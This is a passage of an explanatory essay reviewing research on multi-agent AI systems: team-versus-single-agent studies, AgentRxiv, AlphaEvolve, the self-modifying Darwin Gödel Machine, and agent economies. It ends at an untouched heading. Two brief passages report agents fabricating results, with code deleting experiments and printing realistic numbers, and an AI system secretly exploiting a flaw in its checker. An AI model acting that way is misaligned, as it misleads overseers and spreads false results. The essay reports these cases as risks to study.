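Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require a chain of several facts. They tested four models and gave the single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens (the tokens a model uses to reason before answering). In one design the agents debated, and in another a planner divided the question into steps for a series of workers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time on average, the debaters 38.0% and the planner's team 37.6%. The single agent was also the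 best, or statistically tied with the best, at larger budgets. Teams had a clear advantage only at 100 tokens, which was too few for any of the systems to reason usefully.

The comparison favored the teams in one respect, because it didn't count the extra instructions that several agents need. But answering a question in a few words is very different from doing a research project, which may involve more material than one agent can handle.

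Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested longer tasks in which agents use tools. They compared a single agent with four team designs, using nine models and six sets of tasks:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent directs the others and checks what they return.
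- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the sub-agents message one another.

The table gives average success rates for three of the five set-ups. A few come from the percentage changes the paper reports.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
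| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read filings while another reads the news. The centralised team improved on the single agent by 81% (from 35% to 63%), the largest gain in the study. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office work (66%). Averaged over all tasks and designs, though, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

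In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. All four team designs did worse than the single agent on these tasks, by 39% to 70%.

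The independent team helps separate the effect of messages from the effect of extra agents. On the finance tasks, it scored 20 percentage points higher than the single agent, though its members exchanged no messages. Adding a lead agent raised the score by another eight points. So most of the gain in the study's best result came from dividing the agents' attention or from the extra computation, not from communication. On the other tasks, the independent team is a poor stand-in for isolated copies, because it only joined its outputs together instead of voting or choosing the best one.

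Centralised teams appear to have used about three times as many tokens as single agents, although the researchers describe the budgets as matched. Across all the tasks, the teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per token. The finance gains may therefore come partly from extra computation. The planning losses are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite using more computation.

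Teams helped less when a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, although the results on command-line tasks show that a team doesn't always help below that threshold. The finding implies that teams will become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as models improve. But people will also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fall below the threshold.

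AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can divide up tests of 50 training settings as easily as they divide the finance tasks. Working out why one training run failed is more like the planning tasks, because each test depends on the result of the last. A group of agents might greatly speed up the first kind of work and then have to wait for the second.

Companies have reported larger gains from commercial systems. In June 2025, Anthropic described its research tool, in which a lead agent sends out sub-agents. According to Epoch AI, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

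The 90.2% figure doesn't come from an equal-compute comparison. Epoch argues that a single agent couldn't have used that many tokens well, because models weren't good enough at handling long contexts. That is a good reason to use several agents, but it isn't evidence that they need to communicate. A better baseline would be three or four isolated agents with the same total budget and a simple way to combine their findings.

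### How errors spread, and how often

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that mistakes caused during a run, not of how many final answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents. Centralised teams failed 54%.

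Having a lead agent helped with some kinds of mistakes. Centralised teams left out information they needed 8% of the time, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. But hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, misunderstood messages or clashed over tasks 12.4% of the time, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

An agent that checks another's work might find more mistakes if it runs on a different model. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried mixing models in teams doing web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored two points higher, but the researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

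*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, is the best-known catalogue of how teams of agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers labelled more than 1,600 records of team runs and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: bad system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. They concluded that better models alone won't fix all of these, because even capable people fail in a badly organised institution. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) adds that the researchers tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these weren't enough either.

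However, a list of failures doesn't compare teams with single agents, which fail in many of the same ways. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own system. The most common failures included repeating steps (15.7%), acting against stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task instructions (11.8%), all of which a single agent can do. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, which require a team, together came to less than 3%.

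Communication failures can still be serious. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In the first, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the second, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones reached a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, agents that were trying to agree settled near the midpoint of their estimates. A majority vote would also have had trouble with the first case, but it would at least have recorded the disagreement.

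Nobody knows how often the same behaviour is harmless. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

Some failures have little to do with reasoning. *MASLab* (2025) tested a framework in which agents had to reply in a strict format, and found that formatting errors caused 57% of the framework's failures on a set of mathematics problems. The model was small and old by current standards, so developers can probably fix this problem.

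### Training agents to cooperate

Most of these experiments told models to act as a team without training them to do so. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that this approach wouldn't last. At the time, Anthropic's engineers wrote the sub-agents' roles by hand, and their instructions specified how many to create. Epoch compared this with "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts until better training made it unnecessary. It expected developers to train models to decide how many sub-agents to create, how to divide the work and how to resolve conflicts.

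Training could change the results considerably. In the debate model above, the share of agents with the right answer moved towards 67% because those agents switched to a wrong answer 10% of the time. If training cut that to 2%, the share would move towards 91%, and debate would help all but the strongest groups. Training might also teach a lead agent not to divide a three-step task among three sub-agents.

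Part of Epoch's prediction has come true. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field up to May, reports that the developers of Kimi Agent Swarm say they trained its lead agent. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a team whose lead agent creates sub-agents as it works. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also create sub-agents, but the survey found no public statement on whether the companies trained them to coordinate. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents.

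None of the methods collected in the survey trained agents to decide when to stop, although according to the debate model, it can be harmful for agents to keep talking after they have found the right answer. Researchers also usually tested small or moderate teams, not hundreds of sub-agents.

Even if trained teams are much better, the improvement could be a level effect. It could contribute to a growth effect if the agents' own research led to better methods for training teams.

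A fair test of Epoch's argument would train a model to cooperate and then compare a team of copies with isolated copies at equal compute. It would also need a second model with the same amount of extra training on working alone. Otherwise, the team might win only because its members had more practice at the task.

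## Agents that build on one another's results

In accumulation, one agent leaves behind a tool, a proof, a dataset or a note about what failed, and another agent can use it days later without the two ever exchanging a message. By contrast, a team that debates a question or divides it up usually starts from nothing on the next one. Developers can take accumulation further by training a later model on what earlier agents produced, so that the results are built into the new model from the start.

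In a pure parallel search, no attempt builds on another. Suppose 100 agents each find a change that makes a program 1% faster. If they all start from the original program and the group keeps the best version, the program ends up 1% faster. If each agent starts from the previous agent's version, the gains multiply and the program ends up 2.7 times as fast, though this takes 100 turns instead of one. The agents could also all work at once and then merge their 100 changes, but only if no change depends on an earlier one.

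One agent with good notes could take all 100 turns itself, so accumulation doesn't require a group. Other agents help if they find changes that one agent would have missed, or if many search at every turn and the best result becomes the next starting point. OpenAI combined search with accumulation when it gave its Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution.

### The argument from human history

Evans and colleagues base their prediction of a social intelligence explosion on what they regard as earlier ones. In their account, each past jump in intelligence came from a new social unit, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, regardless of how difficult their habitat was. Language let knowledge build up across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions that can coordinate for longer than any of their members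 can. A Sumerian scribe could run a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the system more intelligent than the scribe. They place language models next in the series because the models learned from the written record of this cooperation.

The primate example fits badly because the usual evidence for it is an improvement in individual brains, even if group living caused that improvement. Species that live in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles complex thought.

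Language and writing are much better examples. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet because people copy an improvement faithfully enough to preserve it until someone adds another. But he attributed this to an ability that individual people have and other apes lack, understanding others as having intentions like their own. Groups may therefore have mattered so much only because individuals had become good at learning from one another. If the same is true of AI, connecting many weak agents won't make their improvements accumulate.

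In a 2004 paper about Tasmania, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a reason why the size of a population might matter too. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher, and a larger population is more likely to contain such a learner. If N people learn a skill, its average level changes in each generation by

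−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where a is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher, b is how much learners vary, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. With a = 7 and b = 1, a population of about 600 just maintains the skill. Ten times as many people gain 2.3 units of skill per generation, and a tenth as many lose 2.3. Henrich used the model to explain why the Tasmanians, a few thousand people whom rising seas had cut off from Australia, apparently lost technologies such as bone tools. Archaeologists still dispute that explanation.

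The economist Michael Kremer proposed a much stronger effect in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention, so ten times as many people make technology advance ten times as fast. Better technology then supports more people, who invent more, so population should grow faster the larger it gets. Kremer found that it roughly did for most of history, until richer families began to have fewer children. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in their crops and animals.

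Henrich and Kremer both support the claim that large, connected populations accumulate knowledge faster, but Henrich's model gives logarithmic returns to population, while Kremer's gives linear ones. Even Kremer's model produces acceleration only because inventions increase the number of inventors, so it gives no reason to expect that a fixed number of agents would cause an explosion just by sharing what they find.

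### Does the argument hold for copies of one model?

The analogy might not hold for code. Agents can copy a file perfectly, so the copying loss in Henrich's formula, a, is close to zero. One agent can then preserve a skill that would have taken hundreds of people to maintain, which removes much of the advantage of a large population.

That leaves b(0.577 + ln N), and b may be small for copies of one model because they tend to try the same things. If b doubled, 1,000 agents would progress slightly faster than a million agents with the original b. The formula describes people learning crafts, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to AI, but it suggests that variety among agents may matter more than their number. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of identical models, perhaps with different instructions, can outperform its members.

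Copies of a model need stored results more than people do, because a scientist remembers last week's failed experiment. A new copy has all the model's trained knowledge but no information about what the other copies did last week, unless someone recorded it.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues, the network scientist Petter Holme doubts the whole argument because groups also produce collective stupidity. He cites the falling returns on academic research as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't scale. He suggests that intelligence may have outweighed stupidity for long enough to produce the knowledge that companies now feed into AI, and that the two may now be in balance. If so, neither people nor agents would get much further, but Holme admits that nobody knows. He also distrusts analogies with human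 society, including his own, because commercial pressure may soon make AI agents quite unlike people.

However, a group of agents can make progress even if most of their results are bad, as long as good results last longer than bad ones. A thousand agents might write 999 useless programs and one good one, and the group would still advance if a reliable test picked out the good one and everybody built on it. Evans and colleagues don't expect crowds of agents to be wise by default either. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents, modelled on courts and markets, as into the agents. Returns to academic research may be falling because the remaining problems are harder, not because scientists have become more foolish as a group.

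This reply works only where a reliable test exists, and harder problems would slow agents too. Holme's distrust of analogies is also a good reason to give more weight to experiments on agents than to the history of Sumer or Tasmania.

### Memetic self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues use the term "memetic self-improvement" for the AI version of cultural evolution, after the "meme", a piece of culture that passes from mind to mind. Agents pass on any data that saves later agents some thinking, such as a proof, a simulator or an entry in a shared notebook. The paper contrasts this with genetic self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the code and hardware designs of AI systems.

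Suppose 1,000 agents all need a result that costs $10 to work out and 10 cents to read. They spend $10,000 if they work separately, but only about $110 if one agent works it out and the rest read it. The saving is only a one-time gain unless the agents reinvest it in results that save still more work.

An agent can read an earlier result while it works, if it can find the result and fit it into its context window. Developers can also train the next model on that result. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, improved through this kind of training. Its neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and the network then learned to imitate the search's choices. The better network made the next search stronger. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level without any change to its design.

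The rules of chess determine who has won, but most research has no equivalent way to judge results. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models repeatedly trained on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. They suggest using extra computation to improve the output before training on it, much as AlphaZero did. But this still requires a way to tell which output is better, and they consider the lack of fast, reliable evaluation one of the most plausible reasons self-improvement might stall.

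### Agents that read one another's papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested whether agents do better research when they can read papers by earlier agents. It used a "laboratory" of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. The agents read the literature, ran experiments and wrote a paper, then started on the next one. Their task was to find prompting techniques that would help a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, solve more of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. Without any special technique, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2%.

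For each new paper, the laboratory read five human papers and five from a shared server of agents' work. In a second version of the experiment, it couldn't read any agents' papers, including its own. In a third version, three laboratories ran at once and could read one another's papers as soon as they appeared.

| Agents' papers the laboratory could read | Papers written in total | Best accuracy |
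|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 73.8% |
| Its own | 40 | 78.2% |
| Its own and those of two other laboratories | 120 | 79.8% |

Access to earlier papers more than doubled the improvement, from 3.6 percentage points to 8. Without them, the laboratory made little progress after about ten papers. Schmidgall and Moor repeated the experiment with access three more times and averaged 77.4%, so the difference is probably not due to luck.

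Sharing between laboratories helped much less. The three connected laboratories averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4% for the separate laboratories. Each connected laboratory wrote 40 papers at about the same cost as a laboratory working alone, so this is close to an equal-compute comparison. The difference of 1.3 percentage points amounts to six or seven problems out of 500, and with only three laboratories in each group, it could easily be chance. Most of the gain from accumulation came from letting a laboratory read its own work.

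Connecting the laboratories did save time. The three together reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory took 23. The seven papers seem to be per laboratory, in which case the three wrote about 21 in total and did almost as much work as the single laboratory, but finished sooner. The three-laboratory run cost $280, compared with $92 for one laboratory.

Progress slowed in both cases. The single laboratory gained at least six points in its first 23 papers and at most two in the remaining 17. The connected laboratories gained six points in their first seven papers and 3.6 in the next 33. We should expect this, because the technique they were improving never made them better researchers. It helped GPT-4o mini, but the laboratories ran on o3-mini, which doesn't let users change the randomness setting that the best technique needs.

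The laboratories' discoveries were also modest. Schmidgall and Moor found that the better techniques were mostly variations on existing ones. The best technique, which resembles methods people had already published, generates several lines of reasoning and combines them according to the model's confidence. It also worked on other tests, raising accuracy on medical exam questions, for example, from 74.9% to 81.6%.

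### Building on an archive of programs

AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, accumulates programs instead of papers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores new versions. In each round, the system takes one program from an archive to improve and several others as inspiration. A Gemini model proposes a change, the evaluator runs the new program, and promising programs join the archive. The model calls exchange no messages, so one call can build on another's results only through the archive.

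The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 uses. These results count against Holme's suggestion that AI trained on human knowledge may have reached a limit, at least for problems that a computer can score.

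Building on earlier results seems to have been important to this success. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the program that discovered the new matrix methods resulted from 15 mutations. A parallel search in which every attempt started from the original program would have had to propose all 15 at once. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), which deals with multiplying very large matrices, reports better results when each new program started from its parent's best solution as well as its parent's code.

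A system can also learn from programs outside a single line of descent. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports tests of an open-source system of the same kind with parts switched off. Some versions that drew only on other programs beat AlphaEvolve's results, but versions that only refined one line of descent didn't. In packing 26 circles into a square, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

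The same problem shows how progress levels off when the goal is fixed. AlphaEvolve's best score was 2.63586, and CodeEvolve and another later system reached 2.63598, an improvement of less than 0.005%. If 2.63598 is close to the highest possible score for this packing problem, agents can't raise it much further, however much knowledge they accumulate.

Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up AI development, which comes closer to recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one frequently repeated calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the calculation took up roughly 5% of it. If Google cut training time by another 1% every three months, halving it would take 17 years. Another AlphaEvolve discovery recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but so far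 they look like a series of small one-time gains that don't speed up later progress.

A stronger loop is possible, because Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design its next generation of AI chips. The system also found a better policy for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Google hasn't reported whether each round of improvements makes the next one larger or quicker.

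People also do more of the work than the word "evolution" suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions, and a faster search doesn't shorten that stage.

### An agent that rewrites itself

While AlphaEvolve usually improves programs for its users, the coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improve their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

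The researchers started with an archive of one simple agent. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studied its own failures, proposed an improvement and edited its code to produce a new agent. Any new agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. The agents improved their tools and working methods, for example by editing particular lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, so some of the gain may come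 from using more computation per task.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two versions that each lacked one feature, and the full system did better than both. In the first version, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements never made the system better at improving itself. Progress was good at first but quickly tapered off. The second version had no archive, so each new agent had to build on the latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder.

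The comparison with the original agent is good evidence for recursive self-improvement, because it varies only whether improved agents make the later improvements. It shows that feedback kept progress going for longer, but not that progress sped up. A score that can't exceed 100% is also a poor measure of acceleration. One run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one. The agents couldn't change the model or the rules for choosing parents, so both could eventually limit progress.

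The agents' improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%, a larger gain than with the model that had produced the improvements. With o3-mini, the gain was only ten percentage points. A group of agents could therefore carry much of its accumulated work over to a new model, though the work may not be equally useful there.

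### Duplicated work, copied errors and lost variety

None of these experiments had thousands of agents adding to the same body of work. Suppose 1,000 agents try to improve one training script, the program that controls how a model learns. If each picks one of 1,000 ideas at random, they will test only about 630, because some ideas will be picked by more than one agent. If half the agents prefer the same ten ideas, as copies of one model might, the group will test only about 400. Schmidgall and Moor saw overlapping experiments with just three laboratories. A shared list of who is testing what would prevent most of this waste.

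A bigger problem is that the script keeps changing. By the time an agent finishes testing a change, others may have altered the script so much that the change no longer helps. Someone has to test the changes together, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes.

Sharing results also spreads mistakes. Schmidgall and Moor found that some of their agents' papers contained invented results. In some cases, code that was supposed to repair errors deleted the experiment and printed realistic numbers instead. The researchers had to check the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. If 10% of the papers on a server contained an invented result, an agent that read five at random would have a 41% chance of reading at least one of them. Its own paper might then repeat the claim without the evidence that would expose it.

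An archive of programs is safer because the system runs every program before adding it. But a flawed test can produce misleading scores. Schmidgall and Moor mention an earlier AI system that got around its checker, undetected, by exploiting a flaw in how the checker used memory. In a shared archive, a program that cheated this way would get a high score, and other agents would copy it.

Loss of variety is harder to notice because nothing looks wrong. If every agent starts from the current best program, the group may keep refining it and miss a different approach that would eventually have done better. Paquette (2020) similarly argues in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* that when two agents interact only with each other, their knowledge gradually converges and neither can get far ahead.

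A group of agents that always built on its highest-scoring result could lose lines of work that would later lead to better ones. Under that rule, the Darwin Gödel Machine would have abandoned the line that led to its best SWE-bench agent, because two agents in that line, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges agents partly by how well their descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

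*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes other ways AlphaEvolve protects variety. It can keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, or divide its programs among "islands" that evolve mostly apart. OpenAI similarly let groups of agents work separately on Navier–Stokes before passing insights between them. Groups kept apart will repeat some of each other's work, so a large population can't eliminate duplication entirely without losing some variety.

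Even a varied archive can stop yielding improvements if no new information enters it. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares an evolving system that used only its model's knowledge with one that could also search the research literature. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the system without the literature raised its score from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and never improved on that. The system with the literature reached 0.815 in the fifth generation. Improvements often came in sudden jumps, so a short pause doesn't prove that a system can't improve further.

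Agents benefit from reading the literature only while it contains something they haven't used. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on a vast amount of text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. They suggest that a large enough group of agents might still get past the limits of a single model, but the agents would have to test new concepts against the physical world, and sharing results doesn't speed up physical processes such as chemical reactions.

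## Specialisation, trade and existing populations of agents

Agents tend to become more alike when they all build on the current best result, while specialisation makes them more different. Nobody has to plan this specialisation. If one agent can sell software tests for less than other agents would spend on writing their own, the others have a reason to buy them.

Specialised agents get the same work done with fewer resources. The freed resources support more agents, and a larger population has room for specialities that weren't viable before, which free more resources in turn. Genewein and colleagues call this loop cooperative self-improvement, and they distinguish it from memetic and genetic self-improvement. Their human example is Einstein. Even with every scientific text available to him, he couldn't have derived general relativity without other people's work, because he would have had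 to spend his time farming, hunting or gathering to survive.

### Two agents that trade

Suppose agents A and B belong to different firms, and each has 18 hours of computing time. A finished piece of software needs one program and one test. A takes one hour to write a program and two hours to write a test, while B takes six hours to write a program and three to write a test. A can gain from trading with B even though A is faster at both jobs.

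| | A produces | B produces | Finished pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 6 programs, 6 tests | 2 programs, 2 tests | 8 |
| B writes only tests | 10 programs, 4 tests | 6 tests | 10 |

If A then swaps three programs for three of B's tests, A ends up with seven finished pieces instead of six, and B with three instead of two. In the time each takes to write a test, A could write two programs and B only half of one. Economists say that B has a comparative advantage in writing tests. Leaving more of the tests to B therefore raises their combined output, even though A writes them faster.

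But A is software, so B's computers could run a copy of it instead. The same 36 hours would then produce 12 finished pieces without any trade. Comparative advantage matters so much among people partly because nobody can copy the best worker. Among agents, trade is useful when something prevents copying or makes it not worthwhile. A's owner may keep the model private, B may have data or tools that A lacks, or B may be a small model whose hours cost much less.

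Two copies of one model have no comparative advantage over each other, but they can still gain from specialising if each kind of work requires preparation. Suppose each copy has 18 hours and takes three hours to write either a program or a test, but must first spend three hours reading the documentation for that kind of work. If each copy does both kinds, it reads for six hours and finishes four pieces, for a total of eight. If one writes only programs and the other only tests, they finish ten. A single copy with all 36 hours would also finish ten, since it would read each set of documentation only once. So with equal compute, specialisation only recovers what the agents lost by dividing the work, although the pair finishes in half the time.

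This is close to how Genewein and colleagues describe today's groups of agents. Specialisation is often superficial, because the specialists are one general model with different instructions, and the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel. They think it's unclear whether cooperative self-improvement will play a major or a minor role. The case for a major role would be stronger if developers had trained the models for different jobs.

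### What makes the gains compound

The rise from eight finished pieces to ten is a one-time gain. The gains compound only if the owners spend the surplus on more agents, and growth accelerates only if the larger population also makes each agent more productive.

In this example, the owners of 100 agents spend a fixed share of the agents' earnings on new agents, enough to add 10% to the population in the first month. The table shows how fast the population would grow at various sizes, assuming the price of running an agent stays constant and buyers want everything the agents produce.

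| Effect of each doubling of the population on output per agent | Monthly growth at 100 agents | At 400 agents | At 1,600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Raises it by 10% | 10% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Lowers it by 10% | 10% | 8.1% | 6.6% |

Reinvestment alone gives steady growth, as in the first row. Narrower specialities could put a population in the second row, and the cost of finding, paying and checking so many suppliers could put it in the third. Even in the second row, growth accelerates gently, and its rate doesn't double until there are about 15,000 agents.

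In all three rows, the number of agents grows but the agents themselves don't improve. A population that only translated documents and booked holidays could grow for years without improving any AI model. Cooperative self-improvement contributes to an intelligence explosion only if some of the agents sell AI research or the freed resources are used for it.

Cheaper computing also makes the loop hard to detect. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year, so a constant budget would buy at least four times as many agents each year as the year before, even if the agents never traded. At a fourfold annual fall, about two months of cheaper computing would match the 25% gain from A and B's trade. Rapid growth in an agent economy would therefore be weak evidence that specialisation was driving it.

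### AI research as a set of services

A loop of this kind doesn't need any single agent that can do all of AI research. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before today's language models existed. He described advanced AI as a collection of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a person or another program. Broad services use narrower ones, and some services only coordinate others.

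AI research is a set of tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. Drexler pointed out that these tasks are only loosely connected and none requires universal competence. Developers can automate them one at a time, and each automated task speeds up work on the rest. Suppose one system finds a better training algorithm, and a second uses it to train a better translator. AI has helped to improve AI, yet neither system has changed itself, and the translator can't do AI research. In this account, recursive self-improvement happens in the development process as a whole and not inside any one agent.

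Drexler concluded that an agent able to redesign itself would be harder to build than the separate services, and so wasn't on the shortest path to an intelligence explosion. This is a good reason to think an explosion could begin without Good's ultraintelligent machine. AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini, the model it runs on, fits Drexler's account of separate services well.

He thought services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design would, or readily could, run on substantially distinct systems. This expectation has held up less well, since general-purpose language models now handle a wide range of such tasks. A developer who needs a new service can often write new instructions for an existing model, which weakens the case for specialisation. He also expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

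Drexler's argument doesn't require trade either, because one company could own every service and decide how they fit together. His account therefore supports an explosion spread across many systems, but those systems could all be inside one laboratory or, as the economist Robin Hanson expects, across an economy.

### When a group acts as one agent

Genewein and colleagues suggest that many human-level agents could combine into a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. They take the idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed it for human organisations.

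A group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents must decide whether to fund an experiment, which they should do only if it is both promising and affordable. The first agent thinks it is both. The second thinks it is promising but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unpromising. Only the first would fund it. But if the group votes on the two questions separately, it finds the experiment both promising and affordable, each by two votes to one, and so funds it. Predicting what the group will do therefore requires knowing its voting rule as well as its members' opinions.

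Developers might build such groups deliberately, or they might form through trade in AI services. A group agent isn't necessarily clever, though. In the vote, the two majorities could just as easily have led to a bad decision that two of the three members would have avoided.

Group agents might also make markets less important. Human organisations need layers of management because nobody can listen to thousands of people at once. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. If a central agent can take in that much information, it may be able to assign specialities directly instead of relying on prices. They expect the choice between central planning and markets to depend on the situation.

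### Markets for agents' work

Central planning is least likely where agents belong to owners with different interests. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call an economy of AI agents emergent if it arises without a plan and intentional if someone designs it. It is more permeable the more easily events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect that, without deliberate action, a large agent economy will develop that is both emergent and permeable.

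Science is one example. An agent working for one laboratory may need a simulator, a dataset or time on an instrument that another organisation owns. If it could pay that organisation's agent directly, the two could agree on access in far less time than a human grant committee takes to decide.

Trade encourages useful specialities only if payment reaches the agents that did the useful work. Suppose a user pays Agent 1 for an answer, but Agent 1 relied on Agent 2, which relied on Agent 3. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to flow back along the whole chain in proportion to each agent's contribution. Agents that keep supplying useful parts could then charge more, which would give them a reason to specialise in what they do best.

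Measuring each agent's contribution is difficult. If the user pays $1 for an answer that needed all four agents, removing any one of them would lose the full $1. By that measure each agent contributed $1, and their contributions add up to $4. Splitting the $1 equally makes the shares add up, but it overpays an agent that was easy to replace. The problem is harder in research, because a result may prove valuable only years after publication.

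Agents can also trade badly. In late 2025 Microsoft researchers released *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which agents acting for customers search for restaurants or home-improvement contractors and negotiate with agents acting for the businesses. The experiments used 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search tool worked perfectly, but they did much worse under realistic conditions and with more options. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

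That bias would matter a lot to cooperative self-improvement. If buyers reward speed, reinvestment will fill the population with agents that specialise in answering first. Better training could presumably reduce the bias. The researchers assigned each agent its role as a buyer or a seller, so the experiment tested whether agents can trade, not whether they develop their own specialities.

Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They also warn that fast automated trading can fail suddenly, as many people think it did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed and trading programs made the fall worse. But they also cite a traffic-control study in which planners had to compete to reach the best result for everyone. The case for markets therefore depends on the details of the market, which nobody has yet reported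 for a large economy of research agents.

### What happened on Moltbook

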